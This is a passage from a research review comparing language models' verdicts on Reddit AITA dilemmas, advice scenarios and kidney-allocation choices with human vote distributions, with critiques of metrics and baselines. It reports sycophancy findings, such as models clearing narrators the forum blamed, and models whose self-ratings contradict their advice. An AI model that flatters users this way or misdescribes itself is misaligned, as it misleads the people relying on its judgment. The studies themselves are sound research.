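The majority and even-split models had almost the same mean gap but very different signed scores. But positive and negative scores can cancel when averaged. A model that scores +0.4 on divided dilemmas and −0.4 on clear ones would average zero, so researchers should report the two groups separately.

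Taubenfeld and colleagues compare a and b directly. They found self-agreement of more than 91 percent on evenly divided scenarios, which corresponds to a signed over-concentration above +0.41. Comparing 20 model runs with ten human votes introduces a small bias, because smaller samples overstate agreement more. A model exactly as divided as an evenly split population would score about −0.035 on average, rather than 0. Russo and colleagues avoid this bias by running the model once for each human vote.

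*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) uses a similar measure with the sign reversed. It subtracts the entropy of the human answers from the entropy of the model's answers, so a positive value means the model is more divided than people. But the paper takes the absolute value before averaging, so the average doesn't show whether the model was too divided or not divided enough.

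### Why results by consensus need baselines

Researchers often sort dilemmas by consensus level and plot the mean gap for each group. The plot is easy to misread because even a model that ignores the dilemma produces a clear trend. At a consensus level of c:

- A model that always takes the majority side has a gap of 1 − c.
- A model that always divides 50–50 has a gap of c − 0.5.

As consensus rises from 0.5 to 1, the first model's gap falls from 0.5 to 0, and the second model's rises from 0 to 0.5. The two are equal at a consensus level of 0.75. A model that picks the majority's side and never adjusts its spread will have a smaller gap when people agree more, so a shrinking gap doesn't show that divided dilemmas are harder for a model to understand.

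On dilemmas where people split nearly evenly, Russo and colleagues report average gaps between model and human judgments of about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for a panel of models. A model that always took the same side on a given dilemma would have a gap of about 0.5, so these verdicts retain some of the human spread. But a coin toss would have a much smaller gap, 0.1 or less if the shares were exact.

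Some of Ni and colleagues' results look different under the same check. On their high-disagreement set, where the minority label has at least a third of the votes, a constant 50–50 answer can't have a gap above 0.167. When the language models stated the shares, their mean gaps, averaged over model sizes, ranged from 0.19 to 0.29, so by this measure they all did worse than an answer that uses no information about the items. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told that every item in the set was divisive. The gap on this set mainly measures how readily a model predicts disagreement. On the randomly chosen items, the average variance correlations were positive, from 0.06 to 0.42, so the models identified to some extent which items divide people.

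A third useful baseline predicts the same distribution for every dilemma, the typical one in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues included a version of it in their competition, and two systems did worse than it at predicting how annotators had divided over irony.

### What to report

For two-answer moral dilemmas, a report that would let readers tell the different errors apart would include:

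1. The mean gap, along with the error of side and the signed over-concentration, for divided and clear dilemmas separately.
2. The scores of constant baselines on the same dilemmas: always the majority side, always 50–50, and the dataset's average share.
3. The noise ceiling, or floor for a gap, given the number of votes and model runs.
4. A confidence interval for each score and for the differences between models.

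Variance correlation is a useful addition when the dilemmas cover a wide range of consensus levels.

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) shows how much reference points help in interpreting a score. It compared how people and models labelled expressions of solidarity in the debates. The total variation distance from the human labels was 0.49 for an ensemble of models and 0.75 for a randomized baseline, while two groups of human annotators differed by 0.45. The ensemble therefore covered 87 percent of the gap between the baseline and human figures, though 0.49 looks poor by itself. With broader categories, the ensemble's distance improved to 0.32, but it covered only 68 percent of the gap because the human figure fell to 0.19 and the baseline to 0.59.

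To compute a confidence interval by bootstrapping, researchers draw dilemmas at random with replacement, recalculate the score, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95 percent of the results. To compare two models, they should bootstrap the difference between the models' gaps on each dilemma, because both models judge the same dilemmas. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across dilemmas, the 95 percent interval for its average is about ±0.04 with 100 dilemmas and ±0.01 with 1,600.

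Whether a difference between two systems' scores is statistically significant depends partly on the number of items in the dataset. Leonardelli and colleagues tested the significance of differences between systems in the competition. On the paraphrase data, which has only 500 items in total, systems with distances of 0.983, 1.120 and 1.200 tied for first place. On the irony data, which has 18,778 items, a system that scored 0.439 was significantly worse than one that scored 0.422.

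## Verdicts on dilemmas posted to Reddit

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo and colleagues, compares models with AITA voters by vote share instead of by the forum's single verdict. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies, and prepared them in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retold each post as a plain story without the forum's abbreviations and conventions.
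2. The researchers asked the same model three times whether each retelling still resembled an AITA post. They kept only the 7.2 percent that it never flagged.
3. They counted NTA votes as "acceptable" and YTA votes as "unacceptable", and dropped the other verdicts.

The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as humans had. Each time, the model had to say whether the main actor's behaviour was morally acceptable and give a short reason.

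### Gaps by model

The table gives the mean gap at two temperatures. The main results use temperature 1.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
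| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

In the text, Russo and colleagues summarize the results as 0.25 for the GPT models (which here include o1 and o3-mini), 0.28 for the Claude models and 0.22 for the council. All ten models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. They are several generations old as of October 2026, so current systems may behave differently.

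At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same verdict every time, so the left column mostly reflects which side it took. A model that always took the majority's side would have a gap of about 0.25 here, because the dilemmas are spread evenly over the consensus levels. Taking the minority's side on a dilemma with consensus level c adds 2c − 1 to the gap, or 0.5 on average. If each model took the minority's side equally often at every consensus level, GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.34 would mean it did so on about 18 percent of dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.41 would mean about 32 percent.

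Raising the temperature to 1 reduced every model's gap by 0.03 to 0.12. More varied answers narrow the gap on dilemmas that divide people, and they also narrow it when a model favors the verdict that most people reject.

For the council, the researchers drew a model at random for each verdict. The council's advantage is partly arithmetic, because combining one-sided models that take opposite sides produces divided verdicts. Sampling error aside, a council that draws equally on its members can't have a larger gap than their average, which here is 0.29. The council's gap was 0.22, so the models' errors partly cancelled. That can happen even if the models disagree for reasons unrelated to why people disagree.

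Russo and colleagues also tested whether the gap came from differences between the model's outlook and the voters'. They told models to answer as Reddit users of a particular age and gender, drawn from what commenters had said about themselves. The mean gap was 0.29 with these personas and 0.27 with personas based on inferred scores for age, gender and political leaning. Both gaps are larger than the GPT models' gaps without a persona.

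### Gaps by level of consensus

According to Russo and colleagues, models matched people well when at least 90 percent of people agreed, and worse as agreement fell. Near an even split, the gap reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. A gap of 0.34 on an evenly divided dilemma means the model gives the same verdict in 84 percent of runs. Sampling noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.10 on such a dilemma.

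The high-consensus results look less favourable when compared with the constant baselines. The table shows these baselines alongside the published figures, using the midpoint of each consensus band and treating the figures for near-even splits as averages for the lowest band. The middle row shows what the overall averages imply for the other four bands.

| Consensus level | Always the majority's verdict | Always 50–50 | GPT models | Council |
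|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.6–1.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Over the whole dataset, the GPT models did no better than either baseline. On divided dilemmas, they beat a predictor that always gives the majority's verdict, because their answers varied somewhat. On the rest, they did slightly worse than that predictor, which has the advantage of knowing how people voted. The models clearly used the content of the stories, since the gap between a coin toss and human verdicts would have grown as people agreed more. But the gap shrinks as agreement rises for any model that usually picks the popular side.

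*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a comparison of models with commenters on r/relationship_advice, where users ask what to do about a partner. In 153 threads about abuse, infidelity or threats to safety, at least 70 percent of the qualifying comments used language that favoured leaving. On a measure of how far advice leaned towards leaving, the top comments scored 0.87, Gemini 0.57, DeepSeek 0.56, GPT-4.1-nano 0.37 and Ministral 0.34. The gap was wider in threads where commenters agreed more, because the models stayed cautious.

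The two results are compatible because Russo and colleagues required a verdict, whereas a model giving advice can sympathize and leave the decision open. *Recognition Without Authorization* also attributes part of the widening gap to the forum, whose members agree most when a post fits a familiar pattern such as infidelity.

### What the rewriting changed

Russo and colleagues rewrote the posts because models might repeat verdicts memorized from the large amounts of Reddit text they train on, and because models tend to side with whoever tells the story.

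According to the preprint by Russo and colleagues, the posts were newer than the GPT models' training data, so those models were unlikely to remember particular threads even before the posts were rewritten. The rewriting could still hide cues that would make a model imitate the forum's habits. The filter checks whether a text looks like an AITA post, so it tests for those cues but not for memory, since a model can recognize the style without remembering the thread. It also discarded 92.8 percent of the retellings, so the remaining dilemmas are the ones that least resemble ordinary AITA posts. Models trained since then may have seen the original threads, so repeating the test with current models would require newer posts.

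GPT-4o-mini rewrote and filtered the stories, and was also one of the ten models that judged them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rewriting and excluded it from the evaluation in case it favoured its own prose.

Evidence on whether models side with the narrator comes from comparing results on the original posts and rewritten versions. On the original posts, Russo and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.12 when more than 90 percent of commenters supported the narrator and above 0.35 when more than 90 percent opposed the narrator. After rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

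If 95 percent of people condemn the narrator, a divergence of 0.35 corresponds to a model condemning the narrator in about 59 percent of runs, and a divergence of 0.14 to about 76 percent (using natural logarithms, with the human shares as the reference). The rewriting therefore removed most of the asymmetry, but probably left the models less unanimous than people on the clearest cases.

Russo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. That is plausible, but the rewriting made several changes, any of which could have affected the verdicts. The published examples are short and in the third person, and they omit the narrator's own voice and the forum's question.

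*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that rewriting AITA posts in the third person changed 27.3 percent of four models' verdicts. Rewriting them in the first person without the forum's language changed 21.3 percent, while repeating the original post changed about 8 percent. Blame tended to move from one party to both or neither, and some of these changes would disappear if only two verdicts were possible. The people whose votes are in the Moral Dilemma Dataset judged the original posts, so part of each gap between human and model verdicts may come from people and models having read different texts.

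To check that rewriting preserved the dilemmas' meaning, Russo and colleagues gave 100 paid participants either original or rewritten dilemmas and asked multiple-choice questions about them, such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute. Readers of the rewritten versions chose the most common answer among readers of the originals 86 to 92 percent of the time. The participants did not judge the dilemmas, so the check does not show whether the rewriting would have changed people's verdicts.

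Some retellings also leave it unclear whom the model should judge. In one published example, a 16-year-old cashier doesn't know a rule about receipts, and her sister, a supervisor, reports her without giving the required warnings. The model has to judge the "main actor", but the story opens with the cashier while the disputed action is mostly the supervisor's. In another, a woman injured in a car accident can't keep the house clean, and her husband berates her and withholds money. Forum users voted on whatever the narrator had asked about, but this retelling includes no obvious decision by the woman for the model to judge.

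### Dropped verdicts and inconsistent figures

Dropping three of the five AITA verdicts can make voters look divided when they mostly agree. Suppose 20 voters blame the other party, 20 blame the narrator and 60 say nobody is at fault. Eighty of the 100 think the narrator did nothing wrong, but once the "nobody" votes are dropped, the rest split 50–50. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting "nobody" votes in the narrator's favour.

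Russo and colleagues report that the dropped verdicts make up only 1.4 percent of the total, which would make the problem small. In the Scruples development set, however, the same three verdicts make up 15.8 percent of votes. The forum's habits may have changed since 2019, but the difference is large enough to need explaining.

Other figures in the paper do not fit together:

- The published version gives 63 percent of the comments as YTA and 27 percent as NTA. The preprint gives the same percentages the other way round. Neither version accounts for the missing 10 percent, although both keep only these two verdicts.
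- The paper reports an average of 42 users replying to each dilemma. Dividing the totals gives 30.5 replies per post in the full collection and exactly 32 judgments per dilemma in the final dataset.
- Each of the five bands of consensus contains 323 or 324 dilemmas. So even a spread would be surprising without deliberate selection. Chen and colleagues had to oversample divided stories to cover the range.
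- A chart of differences between models puts Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.05 behind the council, whereas the table of scores puts it 0.11 behind.

The number of votes matters least, because the expected sampling error on an evenly divided dilemma is 0.07 with 32 votes and 0.06 with 42. The reversed percentages matter more because they determine whether the models shared the forum's general leaning. According to the preprint, models that settled on one verdict for a divisive dilemma usually chose "acceptable", which agrees with the forum's leaning only if most comments cleared the narrator. The preprint's version seems more likely, since NTA is the most common verdict in other AITA datasets, but the filtering could have changed the balance.

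The models' average gap would probably be smaller on typical AITA posts, where clear majorities may be more common than in this evenly spread dataset.

### Agreement between models and with Redditors

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models the original text of 10,826 AITA posts from October 2022 to March 2023 and let them choose among all five verdicts. They took the verdict of the highest-scoring comment as the human verdict for each post. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged each twice because of the cost.

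The table shows how often each gave the two main verdicts, along with two agreement scores. Both scores are values of Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement.

| | NTA | YTA | Agreement with Redditors | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76.4% | 17.0% | | |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
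| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

GPT-4's overall verdict frequencies look close to the Redditors', though the shares printed for its five verdicts add up to only 88 percent. It agreed with the Redditors much less on individual posts, with an alpha of 0.34. Two judges who each answered NTA ("not the asshole") about three quarters of the time would agree on roughly 60 percent of posts by chance. An alpha of 0.34 adds about a third of the remaining 40 points, for a total of about 74 percent. This is slightly below the 76.4 percent GPT-4 would have matched by answering NTA to every post.

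The models also disagreed with each other. The highest alpha between any two was 0.33, for Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison. In one post, the narrator refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. Two models blamed the narrator, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both. The top Reddit comment blamed the narrator because of the risk of pregnancy, which most of the models did not consider.

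Newer models seem to agree with each other more. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* compares GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B on posts from 2025. Pairs of these models gave the same verdict on 63 to 77 percent of posts, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure corrected for chance) of 0.32 to 0.62. Three of the seven earlier models were small, with about seven billion parameters, so greater size may explain some of the difference.

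Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the seven models' verdicts with the full distribution of comments. The more models answered NTA to a dilemma, the larger the average share of commenters who did, and the same was true of YTA. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison, the share of commenters who gave a verdict also generally rose with the number of repeated runs in which the model gave it. How consistently these models gave a verdict was therefore some indication of how much people disagreed.

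Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that the group of models approximates the Redditors' consensus. Their result shows that the models' support for a verdict rises with the Redditors' support, but not that the gap between them is small. Llama 2 and Mistral almost never answered NTA, so even a post that every Redditor judged NTA would usually get NTA votes from at most five of the seven models. The council in the Moral Dilemma Dataset is a more direct test of the gap, which averaged 0.22.

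### Siding with the narrator

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gave models 2,000 AITA posts in which the forum had judged the narrator to be at fault (YTA). On average, the models returned a verdict of not at fault for 51 percent of them.

This figure alone doesn't show that models favour narrators, because a model that ignored the story and cleared half of all narrators would score about the same. The forum's verdict also may not reflect a consensus. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model clears a narrator whom the forum blamed and how often it blames one whom the forum cleared. A bias towards narrators would raise the first rate but not the second.

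The verdict frequencies from Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest that this bias varied between models. Claude Haiku answered YTA on 8.3 percent of posts, compared with 17 percent for Redditors, so the model must have missed at least half of the forum's YTA verdicts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed narrators more often than Redditors did.

Researchers can also test a model by showing it both sides of a conflict, each told by a different narrator. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models affirmed both perspectives in nearly half of AITA cases. This test does not depend on the forum's verdict, but affirming both perspectives is reasonable when nobody is at fault.

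Models can judge a narrator more harshly when the narrator denies doing wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" increased the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. In one story, the narrator questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When such a line replaced his closing question, three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

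The prompt had a larger effect. When the researchers moved the instructions, removed them, or asked for the explanation first, 2,110 verdicts switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, 1,715 of them from blaming to clearing. Some of this shift is expected, because the sample contained more blamed narrators than the forum does. But the effect was strongest when the models were free to give advice without a verdict, which is how most people probably use them.

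A receptive tone can also be mistaken for agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested four common indicators of sycophancy, including validation of the user's feelings and indirect wording, on posts the forum had judged YTA. Making human comments sound more receptive raised their sycophancy scores, even though their conclusions stayed the same. A model that gently tells a narrator they were wrong could therefore score as sycophantic while giving the same verdict as the forum.

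The narrator's gender may matter too. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tests each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female narrator and male or female other party. It reports a bias in women's favour that general leniency does not fully explain. If models excuse some narrators more readily than others, their average rate of siding with narrators may not show it.

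## Advice and allocation scenarios: one-sided answers and missed consensus

AITA voters usually judge conflicts that have already happened. People who ask a chatbot for advice still have a decision to make, and a hospital with one kidney must still choose between two patients. Researchers have compared human and model choices in both settings.

### How STAR was built

Taubenfeld and colleagues built STAR, their set of advice requests, from psychological questionnaires. They started with 260 statements that people normally rate as descriptions of themselves, such as "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes". They dropped those that can't be turned into advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rewrote the remaining 155 as recommendations a chatbot could make. The statement quoted above became a recommendation that people try to see things from the side of whoever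 upset them.

Gemini 3, a Google model, then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement. Each scenario is a short request for advice with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. The researchers had Gemini make some scenarios clear-cut and others balanced, so the number of divisive scenarios in STAR is a poor measure of how often people disagree in daily life.

Three annotators checked each of the 2,480 scenarios, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted. To test whether the annotators were paying attention, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements. Annotators rejected 87 percent of these, compared with 8 percent of the normal ones. Ten people then chose the preferable action in each remaining scenario, producing about 23,000 judgments. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes these as 23,000 scenarios.

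The statements measure empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Some of the resulting scenarios are about what people owe each other, but others are mainly about prudence, such as whether to book a cheap trip to Iceland before checking one's savings. STAR is therefore evidence about social and practical advice, and only partly about moral judgment.

The 25 models ranged from Gemma 3 1B, small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini 3 Flash sorted their answers. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and were among the models tested. This overlap probably matters less than it would if Gemini had graded the advice, because human votes determined which action counted as the consensus.

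### One-sided answers where people divide

Small samples make any source look somewhat one-sided, so the table compares the models' average agreement on evenly split scenarios with the agreement expected from an evenly divided source that gives the same number of answers.

| | Observed agreement | Expected from an evenly divided source |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 20 answers | Over 91% | 59% |
| Ten models, one answer each | Over 83% | 62% |

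An evenly divided model would split at least as lopsidedly as 18–2 on only about one scenario in 2,500, so sampling error can't explain the first row.

Some scenarios that split ten voters 5–5 would divide a larger public less evenly. But even if the true split were 70–30 on all of them, average agreement among ten independent voters would be only 71 percent. An average of 83 percent requires a true split of about 83–17. With that split, ten voters would divide 5–5 in only about one of every 70 scenarios.

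The second row also shows that the models tend to favour the same actions. If each of the ten always gave the same answer but had chosen that answer independently of the others, their average agreement would be about 62 percent. The actual figure is 83 percent, which means that a user who switches from one of these models to another would get the same recommendation at least 69 percent of the time, whereas two people from an evenly divided public would agree half the time.

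The result was similar with one model per developer, so any training data and methods shared by models from the same developer are not the main explanation for the agreement. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not test what causes it, but different developers may train on much of the same text or reward similar advice.

### The wrong side where people agree

In scenarios where 80 to 90 percent of people chose the same action, the larger models' usual recommendation matched the majority's choice only about 80 to 85 percent of the time. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance.

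Errors in the human votes explain only a small part of this. If every true share is equally likely in advance, an 8–2 vote points to the wrong majority about 3 percent of the time, and a 9–1 vote does so 0.6 percent of the time.

In one scenario, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team and asks whether to admit it. Ninety percent of people recommended hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it because vulnerability builds trust. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that several models tended to encourage emotional expression where people preferred composure.

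Grok 4 told a user to book a trip to Iceland, although everyone who voted preferred to wait. Gemini 3 Flash advised a user to ignore a colleague's damaging lies, but 80 percent of people favoured confronting the colleague immediately.

Each example is a single reply, so it doesn't show how consistently the model gave that advice. The overall score doesn't either, because directional alignment doesn't measure how strongly a model leans. The failures could include cases where the model confidently disagreed with people and cases where its answers were split even though people largely agreed.

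Confident disagreement is probably more common. Most models' repeated answers agreed more than 90 percent of the time even on scenarios that divided people, and there is no obvious reason for models to be less consistent on clearer ones. But a model could be less consistent on the scenarios it gets wrong.

The models' self-ratings did not reveal their errors. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point impulsiveness scale, but on scenarios where less than 70 percent of people agreed, most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

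### Choosing between two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, nine models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The main experiment used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human choices. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption, number of dependents, or a combination of these. Each model judged each pair 60 times at temperature 1.

On average, 17.3 percent of people chose the less popular patient in a pair. The corresponding figure for the models ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper's summary gives 3.0 percent for GPT-4o, but its detailed results work out to 0.1 percent. By either figure, GPT-4o's answers were far less divided than people's.

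People mostly agreed, with an average consensus level of about 0.83, but these models were still too one-sided. In the two pairs where an 18-year-old competed with an otherwise identical older patient, all nine models chose the 18-year-old every time.

Some models are this consistent partly because they nearly follow a fixed ranking. In a second experiment, people and models compared eight patient profiles, which combined two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of health. Someone with a fixed ranking would choose the top profile in 100 percent of its comparisons, the next in 86 percent, and so on in equal steps down to 0 percent. DeepSeek-R1 was within five percentage points of this pattern for every profile, and it ranked all four young profiles above all four old ones. People also generally preferred younger patients, but sometimes chose an older one if the younger was both a heavy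 drinker and in poor health.

A third experiment compared clear and controversial pairs of patients, using votes from 150 people. On the clear pairs, where typically more than 90 percent of people agreed, the models made the same choice as people. On the controversial pairs, most models often preferred the patient the majority had rejected. They gave more weight to the years a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

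The good results on clear pairs are consistent with the missed consensus in STAR. In each clear pair, one patient was better on every attribute that differed, so the models never had to weigh one consideration against another. STAR's scenarios always include a reason for each action, even when nearly everyone favors the same action.

### How often people and models were undecided

The researchers also repeated the main experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it much more often than any model did. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most likely model to choose it, while four models never did at temperature 0 or 2. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always flipped the coin at temperature 2, but they also produced a lot of gibberish at that setting.

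*Who Gets the Kidney?* plots the rates of indecision but doesn't give the exact figures. Another of its experiments allows a rough estimate for people. Four models predicted people's choices correctly 54 to 58 percent of the time when people had to pick a patient, and 41 to 46 percent of the time when people could also flip a coin. The models never predicted a coin flip, so they were wrong whenever a person chose one. If they predicted the other choices equally well in both versions, people flipped the coin in about 19 to 26 percent of cases. The patients in this experiment were randomly generated, so the rate for the 14 pairs may differ.

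Rewording the third option did not make the models much less decisive. They still rarely chose it, whether the wording was that both patients deserved the kidney, that the patients were too similar, or that the model needed more information.

Three of the same researchers later found the opposite with newer models. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested seven both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in all.

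Two patients needed a kidney and had the same prospects, but one had previously smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs. Of the people asked, 67.6 percent gave the kidney to the patient without that history and 3.2 percent gave it to the other, which leaves about 29 percent who wanted to decide randomly. The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6 percent of trials.

In the first study, models could base their choice on differences in age or family circumstances, and they readily did. In the second, the only difference was a past habit. Models rated the unfairness of deciding on that basis at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people rated it at 3.9.

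Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the preference for a random choice depended on how they asked. Five models, four of them both with and without reasoning, saw the third option in four wordings:

- "Decide randomly": chosen in 79.3 percent of trials
- "Leave it to chance": 77.8 percent
- "Flip a coin": 73.5 percent
- "Decline to choose": 59.1 percent

When all 19 configurations answered each question in a separate conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 percent. The preference remained, but the exact rate depends as much on how the test is run as on the models.

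Most configurations chose a lottery nearly every time, which shows a consistent preference rather than wavering. One exception, Llama 4 Scout, almost always chose the patient without the habit and never chose a lottery. Both patterns are more one-sided than people's answers, which were split on whether to hold a lottery.

However, the same answers look falsely divided if each random choice is counted as half a vote for each patient. People then favour the patient without the habit by 82 to 18, while the models do so by at most 59 to 41. Counting random choice as a separate answer shows what the models recommended, while splitting it shows each patient's chance of getting the kidney.

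### Evidence of false division

Clear cases of false division are harder to find than one-sided answers. The best-known early evidence comes from MoralChoice, a set of scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues gave to 28 models in 2023, using several question formats. Most models chose the clearly preferable action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones. But some were uncertain even in the low-ambiguity scenarios because their answers changed with the wording.

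This is close to a direct observation of false division. MoralChoice has no vote shares, but we can reasonably assume that nearly everyone would agree on many of its low-ambiguity scenarios, such as the one about the driver and the pedestrian.

Some models had clear preferences in MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios, and the commercial ones tended to agree with each other. The newer models in STAR behave similarly, but on different scenarios. *Consistency Is Not Validity* found verdicts on MoralChoice that changed with option order. These don't count as false division, because they came from high-ambiguity scenarios, on which people may disagree too.

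In the kidney allocation experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the patients' descriptions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none. All five changes occurred in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

In one such pair, the patients differed only in their number of dependents: one had one and the other had two. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the patient with two dependents in 52 percent of runs. Most people favoured patients with more dependents, so if that majority was large, the model's nearly even split did not reflect their agreement.

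Some apparent reversals in the kidney data are probably recording or presentation errors. For two pairs of patients, six models overwhelmingly chose one patient at temperature 0, the other at temperature 1, and the first again at temperature 2. Raising the temperature shouldn't reverse a near-unanimous preference and then restore it. Because the same two pairs were affected in all six models, the researchers may have presented or recorded the patients differently between runs.

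An average can also make a model look divided when its verdict on each case is consistent. Russo and colleagues' results imply that models condemned the narrator in about three quarters of runs on the rewritten Reddit stories where nearly all commenters opposed the narrator. A model could reach that average by giving mixed verdicts on every story, or by always condemning the narrator in three quarters of the stories and always clearing the narrator in the rest. Only the first model is divided where people agree, since the second consistently disagrees with them on a quarter of the stories. More varied answers would only partly reduce the second model's disagreement with people.

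## The reasons behind matching verdicts

A man tells his parents he has to work on the weekend of their anniversary party, then goes fishing. In each of two groups asked to judge him, 60 percent say he was wrong. Those who condemn him in the first group object to the lie, while those in the second object to a son missing the party.

If the story changes so that the man tells his parents the truth and still goes fishing, hardly anyone in the honesty group objects, while the family-duty group still divides 60–40. A model that judged as the family-duty group does would match the honesty group exactly on the original story but have a gap of nearly 0.60 on the new one. Researchers have therefore begun to compare the reasons that people and models give, as well as their verdicts.

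### Sixty values in Reddit rationales

Russo and colleagues compared the reasons that models gave for their verdicts with the Reddit comments in four steps:

1. A language model called Kaleido listed values for each text. This produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them too specific to count, such as "emotional well-being of Michael".
2. Software grouped expressions with similar meanings into 73 clusters.
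3. GPT-4o-mini named the clusters, removed duplicates and moved misplaced expressions.
4. Five research assistants merged and corrected the clusters. Four of them arrived at the same 60 values.

The table gives the ten most frequent values for each side, as a share of all mentions. Nine of the ten are the same.

| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
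| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Responsibility | 3.2% | Not in top ten |
| Freedom | Not in top ten | 2.1% |
| Top ten together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Autonomy, care and well-being account for about three quarters of the difference between the two totals. The other values on both lists are also more common in the models' explanations, but by much less.

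Russo and colleagues also measured normalized entropy, which is 0 if every mention is of the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. The average per dilemma was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. If 1 means an even spread over all 60 values, six or seven equally common values would produce a score of 0.46, and about ten would produce 0.57.

The difference is larger when all dilemmas are combined. The shares in the table imply an entropy of at least 0.90 for all human mentions and at most 0.71 for all model mentions. People therefore seem to bring up different values on different dilemmas, while models mention the same few. Small samples may exaggerate this contrast. They lower the entropy measured on a single dilemma, probably more for people, whose mentions are more scattered.

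The paper also lists values that are underrepresented in the models' explanations, led by inclusivity at 41 percent and convenience at 19 percent, but these figures are hard to interpret. The paper describes them as differences relative to the models' frequency. However, the 50 values outside the models' top ten make up 18.4 percent of model mentions and at least 64.8 percent of human ones, so on average they must be at least three and a half times as common among people. If the figures compared shares, the largest difference could not be only 41 percent. They may instead compare raw counts, which depend on how much text the models and the people each wrote.

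### What the extractor and the writing style contribute

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built Kaleido, a model that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a briefly described situation. They trained it on 218,000 examples generated by GPT-4. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", the relevant values include honesty, which counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being, which counts for it.

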